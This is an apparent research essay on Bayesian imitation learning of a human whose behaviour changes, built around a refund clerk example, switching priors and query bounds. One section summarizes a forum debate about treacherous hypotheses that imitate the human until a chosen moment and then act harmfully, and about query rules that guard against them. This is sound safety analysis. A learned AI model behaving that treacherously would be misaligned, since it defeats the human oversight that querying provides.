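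A countable hypothesis class cannot contain every curve in a continuous family. The designer can use a grid of 100 values for each of the two parameters, which makes 10,000 hypotheses at 9.2 nats each, but the class then only approximates a clerk whose true values lie between grid points. Hutter instead gives positive weight to every computable parameter value. These values come arbitrarily close to any point, though those with long descriptions get very little weight.

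Between a formula and an abrupt jump lies a slow drift in no particular pattern. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, arrange the possible rules along a line and allow small moves at every step, with a probability that shrinks by a factor r for each unit of distance. The cost of a path then depends on its total length D:

T × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) + D × ln(1/r)

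A refund rate might slide from 85% to 25% in six moves of ten points, at irregular times. With the best r and a known starting point, this slide lowers the log prior by 55 nats. Specifying the start among ten values adds 2.3 nats, for a total of 57. Treating the moves as six arbitrary changes among the same ten values lowers it by 65 nats. The difference is modest with so few values, and grows when the grid is finer or there are more rules to choose from. A straight-line slide with two parameters would lower the log prior by only about 9 nats plus the constant.

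### Short programs

A program-length prior halves a rule's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program, so a rule whose shortest program has K bits has a log-weight penalty of K ln 2 nats, or 0.69 per bit. Hutter shows that no other reasonable prior does much better. If a short program can compute another prior, that prior's penalty for any rule is smaller by at most a constant.

A rule that takes 200 bits, the equivalent of 25 characters of text, lowers the log prior weight by 139 nats, about as much as nine arbitrary changes in the clerk's year. But the reduction is the same whether the rule makes her change nine times or nine thousand. If she becomes strict before every stocktaking and relaxes afterwards, one rule for the calendar covers her whole career. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) proves a result of this kind for sequences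 that switch between several stationary sources. If the switching schedule follows a rule computable with loops of predetermined length, the predictor becomes as accurate as possible in the long run without being given the schedule.

This prior still gives little weight to a change at a time without a pattern. A program that makes the clerk change at step s must contain the number s, which takes up to about log₂ s + 2 log₂ log₂ s bits. For s = 4,001, this comes to 19 bits or 13.3 nats, compared with 9.2 nats when the designer spreads the weight evenly over one year. With the extra 4 nats, the prior covers an unlimited horizon, which an even spread cannot do. Round numbers get more weight. Step 4,096, for example, is 2¹² and so has a shorter description than step 4,001. Hutter describes the same effect in a predictor that has seen the sun rise every day and assigns slightly more probability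 to doom on day 2²⁰ than on a comparable random day. He finds this odd but "not completely absurd", because some things do happen on special dates.

The weak point is the constants, because switching to another programming language changes the number of bits each rule needs. The change doesn't depend on the rule, but it can exceed everything else when there is little data. Hutter addresses this by supplying background knowledge as an additional input and counting only the bits needed beyond it. With the shop's rule book as that input, "follow the rules, with a falling error rate" could be a fairly short program.

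Nobody can compute the full mixture over all programs, so any real system would use an approximation, and the logarithmic bound may not hold for it. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that an approximation can be arbitrarily close to the universal mixture in KL divergence and still make a total squared error that grows exponentially with the complexity of the true rule. The proof uses a history that has a tiny probability q under the mixture but is certain under the true rule. Distorting the approximation's predictions at n points along that history adds at most qn to this divergence, but if the true rule holds, each distortion adds ½ to the squared error. The theorem describes a worst case for deterministic rules, not the typical behaviour of trained systems. Still, someone who changes in a complicated way produces histories that are rare under the mixture, where such an approximation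 can be most wrong.

### Priors over switching

A mixture over all the clerk's possible sequences of ten changes would have 3 × 10⁶⁶ members. Nobody could store that many weights, but it turns out that nobody needs to. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, introduced an algorithm called fixed share that keeps one weight per habit and spends a constant amount of time on each. (In this literature the rules are called experts, and the aim is to predict almost as well as the best sequence of experts.)

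Write uₜ(i) for the weight of habit i just before step t, and ρ for the switching rate, which is the assumed chance of a change at each step. After the clerk replies, the algorithm makes two updates:

vₜ(i) ∝ uₜ(i) × the probability that habit i gives to her reply

uₜ₊₁(i) = (1 − ρ) × vₜ(i) + ρ/N

The first line is Bayes' rule. *Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes the second as leaving the weights alone with probability 1 − ρ and redistributing all the weight according to the prior with probability ρ. Setting ρ = 0 gives the ordinary mixture over fixed habits, while ρ = 1 resets the weights to the prior after each step.

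Redistribution keeps some weight on abandoned habits, so they can recover quickly if the human returns to them. Suppose there are only two habits, a lenient one that approves 85% of refund requests and a strict one that approves 25%. After 200 requests handled by a lenient clerk, an ordinary mixture over the two fixed habits has accumulated about 160 nats of evidence against the strict one. If she then turns strict, it takes roughly another 180 requests for the two habits to have equal weight. Under fixed share with ρ = 0.001, the strict habit's weight never falls below 0.0005, so it needs only 7.6 nats to reach equal weight, which takes about eight requests.

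These two lines give exactly the same predictions as a Bayes mixture over every possible sequence of habits, with a prior in which the clerk keeps her habit with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise draws a new one at random. A sequence with K changes in T steps then costs at most

(K + 1) ln N + K ln(1/ρ) + (T − 1 − K) ln(1/(1 − ρ))

The first term is the penalty for the choice of habits, the second for the changes, and the third for all the steps at which nothing changed. For the clerk with ten changes and ρ = 0.001, the total is 155.1 nats, only 2 more than the direct count. *Policy-Controlled Generalized Share* (2026) notes that the penalties for switching and staying balance when ρ is about K/T. Guessing ρ too high adds much more to the total than guessing it too low: the same clerk's total is 222 nats with ρ = 0.01 and 169 with ρ = 0.0001.

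The prior penalty for choosing a habit applies again on every segment, so enlarging the set of habits reduces prior weight more when there are many changes. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) concludes that one should include only experts that improve predictions by more than they add to this penalty. If the designer of the clerk's class allowed twenty values for each approval probability instead of ten, there would be eight times as many habits. That would add 2.1 nats to the penalty per segment, or 23 nats for a year with ten changes.

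Fixed share has two drawbacks. Someone has to choose ρ in advance, and a clerk who never changes keeps paying for it, at about 10 nats a year when ρ = 0.001. Koolen and de Rooij describe several variants that avoid one or both problems. In two of them the switching rate falls over time, either slowly or quickly, and a third learns the rate from the data. Putting the clerk into their formulas gives these upper limits for a year:

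| Prior over sequences | No change | Ten changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share, ρ = 0.001 | 16.9 nats | 155.1 nats |
| Slowly falling rate | 17.1 nats | 178.3 nats |
| Quickly falling rate | 7.9 nats | 213.5 nats |
| Learned rate | 12.2 nats | 160.4 nats |

The quickly falling rate is the only one of the four whose penalty for a steady clerk stops growing, and it suits people who settle down after an unsettled start. The learned rate is a good compromise, but the running time of its exact form grows with the square of the number of steps. Koolen and de Rooij also describe a model for changes that come in clusters, and they discuss an older algorithm, Mixing Past Posteriors, that gives only a small penalty for returning to a habit used before. Their limits hold for every possible sequence of replies, with no assumption about where the data come from.

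Whether tracking changes improves forecasts is an empirical question. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) combined forecasts of hard-drive failures. The ordinary mixture ended about 3 log units behind the best single forecaster, as the theory predicts. Fixed share beat that forecaster by 394 to 420 log units in a quarterly test and by 518 to 527 in a yearly one. Some of this gain may come from averaging several forecasts rather than from tracking changes.

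*Adaptive Bayes exactly tracks information over intrinsic time* (2026) found the opposite on four real data streams, where no algorithm, including fixed share, beat the best fixed forecaster. A perfectly informed switcher would have saved 0.284 per round on an artificial sequence with built-in changes, but only between 0.0005 and 0.0014 on the real streams, too little to offset the penalty for switching. A designer who has recordings of the human could calculate this saving before adding any changes to the class.

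Fixed share solves the computational problem for a mixture, but only part of it for the imitator. The minimum rule uses a top set of individual hypotheses, whereas each weight in fixed share is a sum over all the sequences that end in the same habit. Koolen and de Rooij point out that a standard method, the Viterbi algorithm, can recover the most probable sequence, but the imitator also needs the next most probable ones. Since α has to be smaller than w, the top set for a clerk with ten changes could in principle have more than 10⁶⁶ members.

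### A human who never stops changing

Each further change divides the prior weight of the clerk's true path by about a million. The weight stays positive after any finite number of changes, so a countable class can include every path on which she eventually stops changing. It can also include paths with endless changes if a program can generate them.

Now suppose that her changes are random and never stop. At each step, with probability 0.001, she draws a new habit from the 1,000. The log of her path's prior weight then falls by about 155 nats in the first year and 148 in every year after that, so the weight tends to zero. Every infinite path has probability zero, because even the most likely one loses about 0.1% of its probability at each step. Any countable list of these paths therefore has total probability zero too, and she will almost surely follow a path that is not on the designer's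 list, whichever paths the designer chooses.

A designer could instead put the random process itself in the class. Fixed share is a policy, so it can be a single hypothesis. Giving it a prior weight of 0.1 would add 2.3 nats to the bound on total error, however many years she works. Splitting that weight equally among ten switching rates would add another 2.3 nats. Hutter uses the same step to show that the universal mixture can cope with rules that no program can compute. If a program of K bits computes some other mixture, the universal mixture's total error exceeds that mixture's by at most K ln 2 nats, plus a constant, whatever the true rule is.

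The process loses little prior weight because its target is less demanding. If the clerk's replies are the only thing in the history that reveals her changes, the process gives the correct probabilities for someone who knows only the history, and realizability holds exactly. It still predicts worse than an observer who could see her current habit, by up to 148 nats a year. Its predictions are averages over her possible habits, and the imitator can act on such an average without asking which habit she has now.

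## From prior weight to the number of questions

A single change at an unknown time lowers the log prior weight of the clerk's true policy by 16.1 nats. This raises the upper bound on total error by the same amount for a mixture that sees every reply, but it raises Theorem 1's upper bound on the imitator's questions by a factor of about 10²⁸. Most of that factor comes from the proof rather than from the imitator's behaviour. Some kinds of change do make the imitator ask thousands of questions, but the prior weight alone doesn't show which.

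### The fourth power of 1/w

Theorem 1's bound is |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12). Because α must be less than w, α⁻³ is greater than 1/w³, and the term in brackets contributes another factor of 1/w. The bound therefore grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴ as w shrinks, which Cohen and colleagues call a weakness of their approach.

If the designer sets α to w/100, the true policy stays in the top set with probability at least 99%, by Theorem 2. With two actions, approve and refuse, the bound is then about 4.8 × 10⁷ / w⁴, and each nat of lost prior weight multiplies it by e⁴, or about 55. The figures below for the clerk's year are again illustrative calculations.

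| Quantity | Upper limit | No change | One change | Ten changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total KL error of a full mixture | ln(1/w) | 6.9 | 23.0 | 153 |
| Total squared error of a mixture of the top n hypotheses | 6/w + 3 | 6 × 10³ | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁶⁷ |
| Sum of the imitator's cubed query probabilities | 4.8 × 10⁷ / w⁴ | 4.8 × 10¹⁹ | 4.8 × 10⁴⁷ | 3 × 10²⁷³ |

The second row has no logarithm because the proof of Theorem 1 starts with a mixture of the n hypotheses that have the highest posterior weight, and this group changes as replies come in. A hypothesis can enter the group because it predicted the latest reply well, which adds its weight to the mixture. The probabilities in the calculation can then sum to more than 1, and the proof only limits the expected total excess to 1/w. A full mixture has no such excess because no hypothesis enters or leaves it. The bound in the third row is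 larger still because it also accounts for taking the minimum over individual hypotheses and seeing the human's choice only after a question.

None of the figures in the third row restricts anything in practice. Theorem 1 implies fewer than t questions in the first t steps only when t exceeds the bound. At 10,000 requests a year, the steady clerk would have to work for about 5 × 10¹⁵ years before Theorem 1 guaranteed even one step without a question.

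The bound of 2 × 10⁵⁰ for the travel-agency simulation was equally uninformative about the 487 questions the imitator asked. A rough calculation that is not in the paper comes much closer. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, a wrong hypothesis leaves the top set when the odds against it reach about 10¹⁴ to 1, which takes 32 nats of evidence. Suppose the travel agent says yes to a feature one time in three, and the wrong hypothesis predicts a yes two times in three. Each answer then supplies 0.23 nats on average, so it takes about 140 answers to rule the hypothesis out. Each answer covers all four features for one client but gives no evidence about the other clients, so three clients need about 420 answers. The true number should be somewhat higher, because the questions about a client continue until the slowest of the four features is settled.

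By this estimate, the number of questions grows with ln(1/α), not with α⁻³. Raising α to 10⁻¹¹ would divide the bound by a billion but save only about a fifth of the questions. The simulation is a favourable case because a hypothesis that assigns a client the wrong tastes is wrong at every request from that client, so each answer counts against many hypotheses at once. By contrast, for the first 3,999 steps, a hypothesis in which the clerk changes at step 4,000 makes the same predictions as one in which she never changes.

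### Ten thousand change times

Suppose the clerk approves every request but may at some point switch to refusing every request. The designer gives half the prior weight to the hypothesis that the clerk never changes and divides the other half equally among 10,000 change times, one for each step of the year, so each change time has a weight of 0.00005.

In the ranking for the top set, which holds at most 1/α hypotheses, the hypothesis of no change comes first and the change times follow in a tie. The nth change time is in the top set if

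0.00005 ≥ α × (0.5 + 0.00005 n), or n ≤ 1/α − 10,000

With α = 10⁻³, the right-hand side is negative, so the top set contains only the hypothesis of no change. The imitator approves every request and never asks. Without answers, its posterior weights never change, so at the end of the year it assigns probability 1/2 to the clerk having changed but is still approving every request. If she changed at step 4,000, it has made 6,001 wrong decisions.

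With α = 10⁻⁵, the right-hand side is 90,000, so all the change times are in the top set. At step 1, the hypothesis with change time 1 predicts a refusal and the others predict an approval. Each action therefore has a minimum probability of 0 across the top set, so the imitator asks. The clerk's approval rules out change time 1, but at step 2 the next hypothesis predicts a refusal, so the imitator asks again. This continues until the clerk changes. Her first refusal rules out every hypothesis except the true one, and the imitator never asks again. If she never changes, the imitator asks 10,000 times.

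Halving the caution setting α from about 0.0001 to 0.00005 changes the imitator from never asking to asking every time. This is consistent with the theorems. At α = 10⁻³, α exceeds the prior weight of every change time, so Theorem 2 gives no protection for a clerk who changes.

Random behaviour weakens the pattern but doesn't remove it. Suppose all requests are for refunds, and the clerk's approval rate is 85% before the change and 25% after it. With α = 10⁻⁵, the minimum probabilities are 0.25 for approving and 0.15 for refusing, so the imitator asks with probability 0.6. It rules out old change times after a few answers, but each step brings a new possible change time, so the query probability stays at 0.6. A clerk who never changes gets about 6,000 questions in the year.

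The limit of 1/α also restricts how long the imitator can keep watching for a change. With half the weight on no change and the rest spread evenly, α = 10⁻⁵ allows 50,000 change times, which cover five years. A designer could list infinitely many change times with shrinking weights, but for any fixed α, only finitely many can enter the top set while the clerk stays the same. After the last of these, the imitator stops asking and would miss a later change.

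### Hypotheses that deviate once

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a more general version of this problem in the comments on michaelcohen's forum post about the algorithm. In his example, there are N hypotheses about a human who never acts at random, and one of them is correct. The imitator faces N decisions, each potentially catastrophic. At one decision, which nobody can identify in advance, all the bad hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single bad hypothesis disagrees with the rest and treats the correct action as the catastrophic one. The imitator cannot tell the decisions apart, so Christiano concluded that it has to ask about all of them. The number of questions then grows like 1/w instead of ln(1/w). He thought that w for a real human could well be below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, which would make this impractical.

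michaelcohen (Michael Cohen, the first author of the paper) accepted the conclusion but found the case far-fetched. If the imitator's first observation were a paragraph of ordinary text, he argued, at least half of the hypotheses that outweigh the true one would have predicted something else. The true policy's weight would therefore grow exponentially at first, and the number of questions in this phase would grow only with ln(1/w). What might remain afterwards are treacherous hypotheses, which predict the human well until some chosen moment and then predict something harmful. By then the number of questions would depend on the ratio of their total weight to the weight of the true policy, and he considered a linear dependence on this ratio acceptable.

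Christiano replied that a theorem should then cover this step, since the argument relies on it. He also doubted that the ratio would be small. If an accurate description of the human takes a trillion bits, it would not be surprising if it needed 100 bits more than a treacherous one, and the ratio could then be around 2¹⁰⁰. Cohen guessed that the treacherous description would be longer, because it has to compute the truth and also determine when to depart from it. Christiano disputed this, and they did not settle it.

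A list of possible change times has the same structure as a set of treacherous hypotheses, though none of its hypotheses is treacherous. Each one makes the same predictions as "never changes" until its own change time, and different predictions after that. A designer who doesn't know when the human will change ends up with 10,000 of them. Cohen's first argument does not help here, because hypotheses with change times spread over a year all predict the same first paragraph, and the same first month.

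Another of his arguments applies better to a changing human. He expected the treacherous turns of many hypotheses to fall at the same moments, because some moments matter more than others, so one question would deal with many hypotheses. Human changes may also cluster, for instance around a new manager or the end of a holiday. If the clerk's habits can change only at the start of a working day, the imitator in the example has to ask at 249 steps in the year instead of 10,000.

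The number of questions in such cases is also limited. If no hypothesis involves chance, the imitator asks only when two members of the top set predict different actions, and any answer rules out at least one of them, so N hypotheses can cause at most N − 1 questions. (This argument is not from the discussion.) For a class of 10¹⁰ such hypotheses, the limit is about 10¹⁰ questions, which is still too large to be useful for a single year but far below Theorem 1's 4.8 × 10⁴⁷.

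### Asking every time, or accepting a delay

No other learner could avoid the 10,000 questions if a wrong decision is never acceptable. When request 4,000 arrives, a learner can't tell a clerk who switches to refusing at that step from one who never changes. Approving would be wrong for the first clerk and refusing would be wrong for the second, so the learner has to ask. The same reasoning applies at every other step. If the learner may err with a probability of up to 1%, no matter when the change comes, it can skip only about 1% of the questions, and a steady clerk still has to answer about 9,900.

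Accepting a delay helps far more, because a clerk who has changed stays changed, and any later question reveals it. A learner that asks at every hundredth step needs 100 questions a year. If the change is equally likely at any step, it goes unnoticed for about 50 steps on average and for 99 at most. Asking at each step with a 1% probability takes as many questions but doubles the average delay, because some gaps are long.

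If the clerk is sure to change once, asking a question every m steps results in 10,000/m questions and an average of (m − 1)/2 wrong decisions. If a wrong decision is as bad as asking one question, the best interval is about 141 steps, with 71 questions and 70 wrong decisions. If it is as bad as asking 100 questions, the best interval is 14 steps, with about 700 questions and six or seven wrong decisions.

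When the clerk's replies are random, one answer is not enough. Suppose again that her approval rate for refunds drops from 85% to 25%. With a question every hundredth step and the even spread of change times, an imitator needs about five answers, or about 500 steps, to consider a change as likely as no change. It could shorten this by asking several times in a row after each refusal. A steady clerk refuses 15% of the time, so about 15 of the 100 regular questions would each trigger a few unnecessary ones. Cohen and colleagues describe a 2021 system by Ryan Hoque and others that asks in similar bursts. Once it starts asking, it continues until its estimated error falls below a second, lower threshold, because people often find a few questions in a row more convenient than the same questions spread over a long time.

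Regular questions would not catch a hypothesis like Christiano's, which is wrong at one particular step and right again afterwards. The human equivalent is a clerk who always follows a rule except on one unknown date, so only a question on that date would reveal the exception.

The imitator also can't keep asking questions on a regular schedule forever, because by Theorem 1 its query probability goes to zero. In the forum discussion, michaelcohen wrote that he looks at the long-run percentage of steps with a question, not the total number of questions. By that standard, asking at 1% of steps for as long as the clerk works could be a good result, even though the total is infinite.

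### Pre-training

Cohen and colleagues suggest informally that the imitator could begin with a run of questions and then use the posterior as its new prior. If half the hypotheses confidently predict one action and half predict another, a single answer nearly doubles the true policy's weight. A modest number of answers could then make w large, which would greatly improve the quartic bound.

They also give a case where this fails. Many hypotheses of similar weight almost agree with the true one, but one disagrees at step 1, another at step 2, and so on, so each answer removes only one hypothesis. The list of change times is such a case.

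For the clerk who changes once, there are 10¹⁰ hypotheses. Suppose she answers the first 2,000 requests herself, over ten weeks, without changing. Her replies almost certainly identify her first habit, which recovers 6.9 nats of prior weight. They also rule out a fifth of the change times, which recovers another 0.2. The other 15.9 nats are for the second habit and which of the remaining dates the change falls on, and her replies so far give no evidence about either. With α reset to a hundredth of the new w, the bound falls from 4.8 × 10⁴⁷ to about 2 × 10³⁵.

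*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), a paper on training programs to work at a computer's command line, formalizes this difficulty. It treats two policies as equivalent if nothing within the training horizon distinguishes them. Extending the horizon can only increase the number of distinguishable policies and the amount of data the learner needs. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, an intermediate horizon gives the best guarantee. In the clerk's case, only about 2 × 10⁹ of the 10¹⁰ policies with one change depart from their first habit within ten weeks. Training on those weeks alone would make estimation easier, but the resulting model could not predict the later changes.

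Pre-training is much better suited to changes that begin early or repeat. The two parameters of a learning curve affect the clerk's first hundred replies, so ten weeks of pre-training would be enough to estimate them fairly well. A clerk who tires during the day shows the whole pattern on her first day, and what the imitator has learned from it can be tested on her second. If a clerk becomes strict once a year, before stocktaking, pre-training would have to last at least a year.

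### Comparing total weights

The top set treats each hypothesis separately. In the example with 10,000 change times, it either excludes all of them, although together they have half the weight, or includes them all, and each one can force a question. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the forum discussion, proposed a rule that adds up the weights on each side.

Her sketch assumes two possible actions, 0 and 1, and hypotheses without randomness. The true policy has a prior weight of at least δ, and the imitator discards anything lighter. The malign hypotheses (her term for the treacherous ones) have a total weight of at most ε. At each step, let p₀ and p₁ be the total prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0 and 1. The imitator then

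- performs 0 if p₀ > p₁ + ε, or if nothing predicts 1
- performs 1 if p₁ > p₀ + ε, or if nothing predicts 0
- asks the human otherwise

If p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε, removing the malign hypotheses could not reverse the majority, so action 0 is as safe as an ordinary prediction without them. When the imitator does ask, the two sides are close in weight, so the answer eliminates about half of what is left. After roughly log(1/ε) questions, the surviving weight is about ε. Each later question eliminates at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more, so there can be about ε/δ of them. The total is about

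log(1/ε) + ε/δ

Christiano agreed that this settles the number of questions for Bayesian predictors and deterministic humans. He expected something like ε²/δ² for humans who act partly at random, because a treacherous hypothesis could then shift the probabilities slightly instead of making an obvious error. michaelcohen was less sure that the result carries over, since probabilities that tend to zero can still have an infinite sum. Christiano's main concern was again the ratio ε/δ, which he thought had a significant probability of being 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also noted that efficient algorithms probably run one hypothesis most of the time, so running enough hypotheses to apply the rule could multiply the computation needed by ε/δ.

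If the designer counts all the clerk's change times as suspect, ε is 0.5 and δ is 0.00005, so the formula allows about 10,000 questions. If she never changes, the imitator asks only 14 by the end of the year. It asks the first at step 5,000, when the hypotheses that predict a refusal have a quarter of the weight, and the next two at steps 7,500 and 8,750. But if she changes at step 100, it makes 4,900 wrong decisions before the first question.

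The reason is that Kosoy designed the rule to guard against malign hypotheses, not to detect changes. She assumes that any predictor whose prior omits the malign hypotheses is safe. In the clerk's case, however, the suspect hypotheses include ones that may be true. A predictor whose prior omits the change times approves forever, which is wrong once the clerk has changed.

A designer could keep the idea of adding up weights and use a lower threshold. Suppose that the imitator asks whenever the hypotheses that disagree with the majority have at least a share τ of the surviving weight. If the hypotheses involve no chance, every answer removes at least a share τ, so the true policy's share grows by a factor of at least 1/(1 − τ). Since it starts at w and cannot exceed 1,

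number of questions ≤ ln(1/w) / τ

This variant and its bound are illustrations, not results from the discussion. With τ = 0.5%, the imitator asks the steady clerk about 138 questions. The gap between questions shrinks from 100 steps at first to 50 by December, because each approval increases the relative weight of the remaining change times. In effect, the imitator derives a regular schedule from its own prior. With 10¹⁰ equally weighted hypotheses, the limit is about 4,600 questions, compared with 10¹⁰ for the minimum rule.

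In exchange, the imitator loses the protection that the minimum rule provides. Under its own posterior, its probability of being wrong is below τ at each step where it doesn't ask, so the expected number of wrong decisions over 10,000 steps can be as high as 50. This trade-off is probably worthwhile for refunds, but it is a bad one where a single action can be disastrous, because the imitator may take an action that the human would never take, even though the true policy is in its class and has been in the top set all along.

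### Humans who vary within an episode

The episodic theory of imitation learning counts complete demonstrations instead of questions. In this literature, a time-varying human follows a different rule at each step of an episode, but the same sequence of rules in every episode. The clerk fits this description if an episode is a working day of 40 requests and she becomes stricter towards the evening in the same way each day.

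Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, consider a learner that copies the expert wherever it has seen her act. With |S| possible situations, H steps per episode and N demonstrations, its expected loss of reward is at most about |S| H² log(N) / N. This bound grows with H² because there are H separate rules to learn and one early mistake can spoil the rest of the episode. An algorithm that also knows how the environment responds to each action lowers the bound to about |S| H^(3/2) / N, which Rajaraman and colleagues show is within a factor of √H of the best possible.

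Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the second cause is avoidable. Their learner picks the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. If the expert's policy is in the class and involves no chance, then with probability 1 − δ (here the permitted chance of failure)

loss of reward per episode ≤ 8 R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest possible reward in an episode, |Π| the number of policies in the class, and n the number of demonstrations. How much the human may vary affects this bound only through the logarithm of |Π|. For the clerk, let each correct reply earn one point, so R is 40. Three kinds of request and two possible replies give eight habits without randomness. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers of days for a loss of at most one reply per day:

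| Her rule within a day | Policies | ln \|Π\| | Days of demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One habit all day | 8 | 2.1 | 1,850 |
| One change, at any request | 2,496 | 7.8 | 3,700 |
| A separate habit for each request | 10³⁶ | 83.2 | 27,800 |

These are upper limits with generous constants, so the ratios matter more than the absolute numbers. Allowing one change in the day doubles the number of demonstrations, while the same enlargement of the class would multiply the imitator's quartic bound by about 10¹⁰. The episodic learner has an easier task because it sees every reply, gets a fresh start each morning and only has to do well on average.

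Foster and colleagues also examine when it helps the learner to question the expert during its own attempts. In the third row of the table, knowing the rule for one request doesn't help the learner predict the rule for the next. Asking questions can then replace the factor R in the bound with μ, the largest loss that a single wrong action can cause. If a wrong reply affects only one customer, μ is 1, and the improvement is up to fortyfold. When the steps share parameters, as in the first two rows, asking questions brings no general improvement. Even with two policies in the class, there are tasks in which every learner loses on the order of H/n, with or without questions. Questions help even less if the expert acts at random, because the loss then generally shrinks only with the square root of n.

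None of this applies to a clerk who changes between episodes, such as from one month to the next. The designer could treat her whole year as a single episode, but n would then be 1, and the limit on the loss would exceed the total reward for the year.

*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) proves that, without such restrictions on the class, some history-dependent experts are practically impossible to copy. The expert in the proof takes the same action at every step until the last, when her action may depend in any way on everything that came before. With S states and H steps, even (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations leave every learner a substantial distance from her behaviour. For four states and 40 steps, this is about 4 × 10¹⁸ demonstrations. A policy with an arbitrary yes-or-no reply for each of 4 × 10¹⁸ histories has a negative log prior weight of about 3 × 10¹⁸ nats.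 A changing human is learnable only if the way she changes can be described in far fewer nats.

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert who makes mistakes that the learner should not copy. With probability η, her action comes from a noise distribution instead of her proper policy, and the learner knows both η and the noise distribution. If the learner has only recordings of the expert, the number it needs to match her proper policy can grow like (1 − η)^(−H). With 5% noise, this is a factor of 8 for a day of 40 requests (H = 40) and about 28,000 for a week of 200. If the expert instead responds to situations that arise in the learner's own attempts, the number needed grows no faster than H². In experiments with language models on school mathematics, training on such responses clearly beat training on recordings when the expert was very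 noisy, and was about as good when she wasn't.

This gives a designer who wants the clerk's judgement without her slips a reason to ask questions during the imitator's own work instead of relying on old records. However, Sriraman and colleagues assume a constant noise level, whereas a clerk's error rate rises through the day as she tires. The Bayesian imitator would also need a different objective, because it copies her slips as well as her judgement.

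## Hidden states and the questions that are never asked

A long list of hypotheses can make the imitator ask thousands of questions. A designer can shorten the list by replacing all the possible courses of a hidden state with one policy that averages over them. The averaged policy can give exactly the right probabilities for the human's next action at every step, but the imitator may still do things she would never do, and it never asks her anything.

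### Averaging over a hidden state

The averaged policy weights the human's habit in each hidden state z by P(z | history), the probability of that state given the history. If the state never changes and doesn't affect the observations, Bayes' rule gives

P(z | history) ∝ P(z) × the product of P(action | z, situation), over the steps with q = 1

The product includes only the actions the human chose. Her state did not influence the imitator's choices, so those choices are not evidence about her state.

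The distracted clerk has one bad day in ten. If she makes mistakes on the first two requests of the morning, the probability that she makes one on the third rises to 46%. If the imitator handled those two requests and made the same mistakes, the probability stays at 9.5%. The correct policy therefore gives different probabilities after identical actions, depending on who chose them. This makes it unfair in the sense of Theorems 4 and 5, although the clerk pays no attention to who handled which request.

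### Red or blue

Suppose the clerk wraps parcels in red or blue paper. She has a favourite colour, which is red or blue with equal chance, and she always uses it. Nothing else in the history reveals it. (The example is invented, but it follows the definitions of Cohen and colleagues.) Her averaged policy is

P(red | history) = 1/2 if she has not wrapped a parcel yet, 1 if she has used red, and 0 if she has used blue

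Let this policy be the only one in the hypothesis class, with a prior weight of 1. The minimum probabilities are then the policy's own probabilities, which sum to 1, so the imitator never asks. It picks a colour for the first parcel at random. Because the clerk did not choose that colour, the probability of red for the second parcel is still 1/2, so the imitator picks at random again, as it does for every later parcel.

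Over ten parcels, the imitator mixes the two colours with probability 1 − 2/2¹⁰, or 0.998, though the clerk would never mix them. Yet each of the imitator's predictions is exact, since nobody who knew only the history could give a better probability than 1/2 for the clerk's next choice. The imitator gets the relation between one step and the next wrong.

The first three theorems hold. The query probability is always zero, so the sum in Theorem 1 is zero. The true policy is always in the top set, as Theorem 2 requires, because it is the only candidate. The gap in Theorem 3 is zero at every step. Theorems 4 and 5 do not apply, because the policy gives red a probability of 1 after a red parcel that the clerk wrapped, but 1/2 after one that the imitator wrapped. Their conclusions also fail, because the KL divergence from imitator to human is infinite over any two or more steps, and an event with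 probability 0 under the human becomes almost certain under the imitator.

One could instead describe the clerk by her actual favourite, using the policy "always red". This policy is fair, but it isn't in the class, so realizability fails and none of the five theorems applies.

The clerk with bad days shows a milder version of the problem. If her averaged policy is the only hypothesis, the imitator has a 9.5% chance of getting each request wrong, whatever the day, and never asks. Over a day of 40 requests, it averages 3.8 mistakes, as she does. But she has a faultless day about one day in nine, while the imitator has one about one day in 54. The imitator also almost never makes twenty mistakes in a day. Her employer may well prefer that, but it doesn't match what she would have done.

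### Uncertainty inside one hypothesis

A probability of 1/2 for red could mean that the clerk flips a coin for each parcel. Picking at random then imitates her faithfully, and a question would be pointless. The same probability could also mean that she has a definite preference the imitator doesn't know, which one question would reveal. The minimum rule responds only to disagreement between hypotheses, so when the uncertainty lies inside a single hypothesis, the imitator doesn't ask in either case.

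*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar mistake in a game with two doors. Behind one is gold worth 10 points, and behind the other is a tiger worth −100. The expert knows which is which and always opens the door with the gold. A naive imitator assumes she chooses at random, does the same, and scores −45 on average, ignoring discounting. Listening at the doors first loses one point, so with perfect hearing the imitator could have scored 9. The expert never listens because she doesn't need to, so the imitator can't learn to listen by copying her. The paper's solution infers the expert's rewards from her demonstrations, adds a prior for the penalty for exploring, and then plans. The Bayesian imitator can gather information more simply, by asking, but its hypotheses have to give it a reason to ask.

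In the clerk's case the designer can supply that reason by splitting the averaged policy into "always red" and "always blue", each with a prior weight of 1/2. The lowest probability of each colour is now 0, so the imitator asks about the first parcel. The answer eliminates one hypothesis, and the imitator copies the clerk perfectly from then on. Both policies are fair, so all five theorems apply as long as α is below 1/2. The change requires one question and halves the prior weight, a reduction of 0.69 nats. For a fixed trait with k equally likely values, the reduction would be ln k nats.

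The averaged policy can stay on the list, but it must not dominate. Suppose it has a weight of 0.98 and the other two have 0.01 each. With α = 0.001, all three are in the top set and the imitator asks the human. With α = 0.05, only the averaged policy is in the top set, and the imitator goes back to choosing by coin flip.

### States that keep changing

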